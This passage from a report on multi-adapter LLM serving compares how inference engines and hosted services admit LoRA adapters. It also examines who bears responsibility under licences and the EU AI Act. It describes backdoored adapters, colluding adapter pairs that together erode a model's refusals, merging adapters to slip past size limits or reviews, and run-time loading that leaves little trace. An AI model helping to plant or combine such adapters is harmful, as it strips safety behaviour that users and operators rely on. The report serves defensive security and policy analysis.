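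If an operator unloads an adapter by command but leaves its files in the folder, the next scan can load it again. The guide's example sets the scan interval to 10 seconds, so an operator who withdraws a dangerous adapter in a hurry could see it return almost at once.

NIM accepts weights as safetensors or .bin files. Safetensors files hold only numbers and a description of their layout. A .bin file normally uses pickle, the format involved in SGLang's adapter-loading flaw, so its safety depends on how strictly the loader restricts what the file can do. NVIDIA's guide doesn't cover this.

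Ray Serve spreads models over many machines. Anyscale's *Deploy multi-LoRA adapters on LLMs* describes a setup in which the server loads adapters from a cloud storage folder at run time. The application is responsible for choosing the adapter. The guide recommends a function that picks one based on the task, the user or the text, and its sample code passes the conversation to that function. The sample contains no permission check, so a developer who copies it has to add one. The engine receives only the adapter's name, with no record of whether a person or a router chose it.

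### Hosted services

Amazon SageMaker customers store an adapter in their own cloud storage and attach it to a base model they already host on SageMaker. They specify one adapter in each call. AWS's *Fine-tune models with adapter inference components* doesn't describe any test of how the adapter behaves.

Cloudflare's *Using LoRA adapters* lists more specific limits: a maximum rank of 32, files under 300 megabytes, two exact file names and up to 100 adapters per account. Uploading through its API requires a token with write permission. Customers can't edit an adapter's files once uploaded, so new weights need a new upload. This prevents new weights from appearing under an old identifier, but Cloudflare plans to allow editing.

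Together AI documents an automatic check of each upload, which rejects files that aren't safetensors and adapters that aren't "compatible" with the chosen base model. The guide doesn't specify whether "compatible" means made for that exact version of the model or only having matrices of the right shape. If the check only covers shape, an adapter for Llama 3 would pass on Llama 3.1, the same mismatch that did so much damage in the experiments by Aharon and colleagues.

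Fireworks also accepts outside adapters. Its *Deploying Trained Models* recommends merging the adapter into the base model for a customer with one adapter, and loading several adapters onto one base model for a customer with many variants. The second option often adds 10% to 30% to the wait for the first token. According to Fireworks' *Custom Models*, uploaded models are private to the account by default. An option in the loading command makes an adapter public, so a single mistaken setting could expose a private one.

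Many of these deployments have only one customer, whose adapters share hardware mainly with each other. Different companies' adapters are more likely to share hardware on "serverless" services, where the host manages the machines and customers pay for what they use. W&B's *Use Serverless LoRA Inference* describes one such service that accepts customers' own adapters.

Adapters also move between companies. Sail Research's *LoRAs* describes running adapters from checkpoints on Tinker, Thinking Machines' training service, without a separate upload. Four organisations can then contribute to one answer: the base model's developer, the customer who chose the training data, the company that ran the training and the company that serves the result.

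The table compares the main engines and services. "None described" means that the guides above mention no safety check, though the company may still perform one.

| Engine or service | Outside adapters accepted? | Several on one request? | Who can load an adapter | Documented checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Yes | No | The operator at start-up; with run-time loading on, callers of the loading endpoint, or users through a resolver | Limits on rank and matrices; no safety test described |
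| SGLang | Yes | No, one per prompt | The operator at start-up; callers of the loading endpoint | Limits on rank and matrices; no safety test described |
| llama.cpp | Yes | Yes, each with its own strength | The operator at start-up | None described |
| NVIDIA NIM | Yes | Request names one; mixing not described | Anyone who can write to the folder, if scanning is on, or call the loading endpoint | Folder must be valid and readable; no safety test described |
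| Ray Serve | Yes | Request names one; mixing not described | Anyone who can write to the storage folder; a request can trigger loading | Two required files; no safety test described |
| Amazon SageMaker | Yes | Call names one; mixing not described | The customer | None described |
| Together AI | Yes | Uploaded adapters run merged; for those trained there, one per request | The customer, with an access token | File format and fit with the base model; no safety test described |
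| Fireworks | Yes | Request names one; mixing not described | The customer | None described |
| Cloudflare | Yes | Call names one; mixing not described | The customer, with a write token | Rank, size and file names; no safety test described |

### What one adapter per request leaves open

Limiting each request to one adapter prevents the engine from combining adapters at runtime, but it doesn't prevent someone from combining them before uploading the result.

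Stacking two rank-16 adapters produces one adapter of rank 32, which is within Cloudflare's rank limit. Whether it also meets the size limit depends on how many bytes are used to store each number. The median file in Kliukovkin's census is 160 mebibytes, at four bytes per number. Stacking two files of that size produces one of about 336 megabytes, which exceeds the limit. At two bytes per number, the stacked adapter takes 168 megabytes and fits.

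An ordinary refusal test would still catch a colluding pair merged in this way, but the table includes no such test. Either the host would have to run one that it doesn't document, or the customer would have to test the adapter before using it.

On Fireworks, a base model that runs several adapters has to use 16-bit numbers. If there is only one adapter, the service can merge it into the base model at 16 bits and then round the result to 8 bits. The same adapter can therefore run at two precisions, and a refusal test of one deployment doesn't fully cover the other.

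Fireworks documents another failure that matters if an adapter carries safety training. If a customer with several adapters requests a hardware configuration that Fireworks hasn't validated for their exact version of the base model, the service drops the configuration without an error and uses a default server. The adapter may then fail to load, or the customer may get the base model's behaviour. The fixed-prompt check suggested earlier for adapters that load but don't work would also detect this.

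When a customer attaches an adapter to a running deployment on Together AI, the service uses the latest revision unless the customer names one. A customer who wants earlier test results to remain valid should name the revision that was tested.

### Why security research hasn't reached the servers

Research on adapter attacks has grown alongside research on serving, but few people have connected the two. Kliukovkin found that none of the 62 serving systems addresses either the admission of untrusted adapters or performance isolation between tenants. The study also concludes that nobody has connected work on backdoored adapters, or on adapters divided by permission, to the serving path.

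The way researchers test serving systems helps explain this. They tested 12 of the 62 systems only with adapters filled with random numbers, and didn't report what they used for another 26. Random weights are often good enough for measuring speed, because the GPU does the same multiplications whatever the values are. But tests with random weights can't show whether an adapter trained for a useful task also weakens the model's refusals.

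Kliukovkin's selection rules limit what the finding shows. The study includes only papers that report a systems measure, such as speed, and excludes work purely about quality, so it would leave out a paper on admission tests that reported only detection rates. Three other papers appear from their abstracts to cover fairness, isolation or trusted hardware, but Kliukovkin couldn't obtain the full texts. The finding is good evidence that designers of serving systems have neglected admission, but it doesn't show that nobody has studied it.

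The gap also exists in security. Ding didn't test the colluding adapters behind a router on a busy server, so a provider can't tell from that experiment how often real traffic would bring such a pair together.

Red Hat is one of the few to have directly connected backdoored adapters with the serving engine, by running Kaplan's adapter on vLLM. The engine loaded and unloaded the adapter while the server kept running, and little evidence remained. Red Hat's recommendations therefore concern the server as much as the file. Besides controls described earlier, such as approving adapters by hash and accepting traffic only from the gateway, Red Hat advises operators to block any deployment with run-time loading switched on, instead of only raising an alert. It also recommends alerts for unexpected changes to the server's list of models, and tests before release with prompts that should not lead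 to any action.

Red Hat sells software that enforces several of these rules, so it has an interest in recommending them, though the rules don't depend on its products. They would keep unapproved adapters off a server, but two approved adapters could still produce harmful behavior if the server mixed them.

### Licences and security guidance

Open-model licences usually place little responsibility on the base model's developer. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers the base model in Red Hat's test, provides the model without warranties and sets no rules about acceptable uses. Meta's Llama licences also disclaim warranties, but they require users to follow an acceptable-use policy and to pass the licence on if they distribute a derivative of the model.

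A tenant that runs a Llama model with an adapter is still using the Llama model, so Llama's acceptable-use policy still applies. It is less clear whether a separate adapter file counts as a derivative, since it contains none of the original weights.

A router makes licences harder to comply with because it can bring together adapters with different terms. For example, the router might select a public adapter for a bank's application even though the adapter's licence forbids commercial use. The provider can prevent this by recording each adapter's licence and removing unsuitable adapters in the same filter that checks permissions.

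A licence also doesn't describe what anyone tested, so organisations often turn to security guidance for that. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security, lists malicious LoRA adapters as a supply-chain risk in its 2025 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. The list mentions engines such as vLLM that can apply a downloaded adapter to a deployed model. It also notes that attackers can use model merging to get around reviews.

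OWASP's advice includes checking suppliers, verifying signatures and hashes, keeping an inventory of components and testing third-party models against attacks. The first three help establish where a file came from and whether somebody changed it. Of these measures, only testing can reveal a composition attack, and the tester must load the right adapters together. The guidance is voluntary, but a contract can make it binding, for example by requiring the provider to keep an inventory of every adapter revision.

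### When a modifier takes on duties under EU law

This report uses the word "provider" differently from the EU's AI Act, where it means roughly whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. I will call that a "legal provider". A company that only rents out servers may not be one.

The legal provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open models. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can also become its legal provider, with duties limited to the modification.

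The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for this. A modifier becomes a legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original model. (If the modifier can't find out that amount, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure.)

An ordinary adapter falls far below this threshold. Suppose a developer trained a base model on 15 trillion tokens, and a clinic trains an adapter for it on 10 million. Training an adapter takes at most about as much compute per token as training the whole model, so we can compare token counts. A third of 15 trillion tokens is 5 trillion, 500,000 times the clinic's total. Even 10,000 such adapters together would reach only 2% of the threshold.

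Mixing finished adapters at run time involves no training, so it doesn't enter the calculation. The threshold is a reasonable way to identify someone who has made a model much more capable, because large gains usually take a lot of computing power. But it is a poor way to tell whether someone has made a model less safe, since training Kaplan's adapter took only a few hundred examples.

The Act has separate rules for complete AI systems, including stricter ones for "high-risk" uses such as judging whether a person qualifies for credit. Regardless of the computing power involved, a company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on it, modifying it substantially, or changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

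As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the legal provider planned for the change in its original assessment. If the bank's assessment covered a fixed list of adapter combinations, switching between them would probably not count as a substantial modification. Adding a stranger's adapter later might count if it affects whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The list of approved combinations would be useful evidence in a legal dispute as well as a technical safeguard.

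The Act also requires a written agreement between the legal provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical help that the legal provider needs. Suppliers who offer components other than general-purpose models to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. This exemption could cover many public adapters. The bank would then remain responsible for its credit system without being able to demand test results from the adapter's supplier.

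### A combination that nobody trained

The hardest case is when adapters from different owners cause harm together, and only the router selected the combination. Suppose a provider's router can mix the clinic's adapter for patient letters with a stranger's adapter for plain English. When a user asks for dangerous dosing advice, each adapter uses up 0.6 of a refusal margin of 1.0, as in the earlier toy example. The router applies both at full strength, so together they exceed the margin and the model gives the advice.

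The base model's developer can show that its model refuses the request, and the clinic and the stranger can each show the same for their own adapters. The provider can show that every file passed its test, and the clinic can add that it never asked for the adapters to be mixed.

Asking which adapter caused the harm doesn't settle who is responsible. Removing either one would have restored the refusal, so both are necessary causes. Suppose instead that the clinic's adapter lowers the margin by 0.9 and the stranger's by 0.2, leaving it at −0.1. Removing either would still restore the refusal, so a test based on removal treats the two adapters alike, although the clinic's lowered the margin much more. In both cases, the model would have refused if the router had applied each adapter at half strength.

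A more useful question is who could have prevented the harm with reasonable effort. That is usually whoever runs the router and decides which adapters it may combine, because they can list the possible combinations, test them or switch mixing off. A stranger who supplied one of the adapters can't test it against private files they have never seen, and the base model's developer may not know that either adapter exists.

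There are good objections to giving the router's operator the main responsibility. A supplier that deliberately builds two adapters to collude should answer for the harm even if the operator failed to catch it, but the supplier may be anonymous or have no money. The operator might also be unable to inspect a tenant's adapter, for example because it runs on trusted hardware. In that case the operator has good reason not to mix that adapter with anyone else's.

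The answer changes with the design:

- If the clinic writes its own routing function, as in Anyscale's guide, the clinic chooses the adapter and the host may see only a name. The clinic should then answer for the choice, and the host for running the revision it was asked to run.
- If the clinic merges the two adapters and uploads the result, it has become the supplier of a new adapter and should test it as one.
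- If the host lets callers set the strengths themselves, it should limit them to strengths it has tested.

The parties can settle much of this in advance by contract. The supplier can name the exact base model and state whether it tested the adapter alone or with other adapters. The provider can state which combinations it tests, at what precision, and how long it keeps the logs. The tenant can disclose which tools the model will control, so that the provider can test with those tools.

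Public adapters often come without a negotiated contract, but their suppliers can still state publicly what they tested. If a supplier says it tested an adapter only in isolation, a provider that mixes that adapter with others can't reasonably rely on the test for the mixture.
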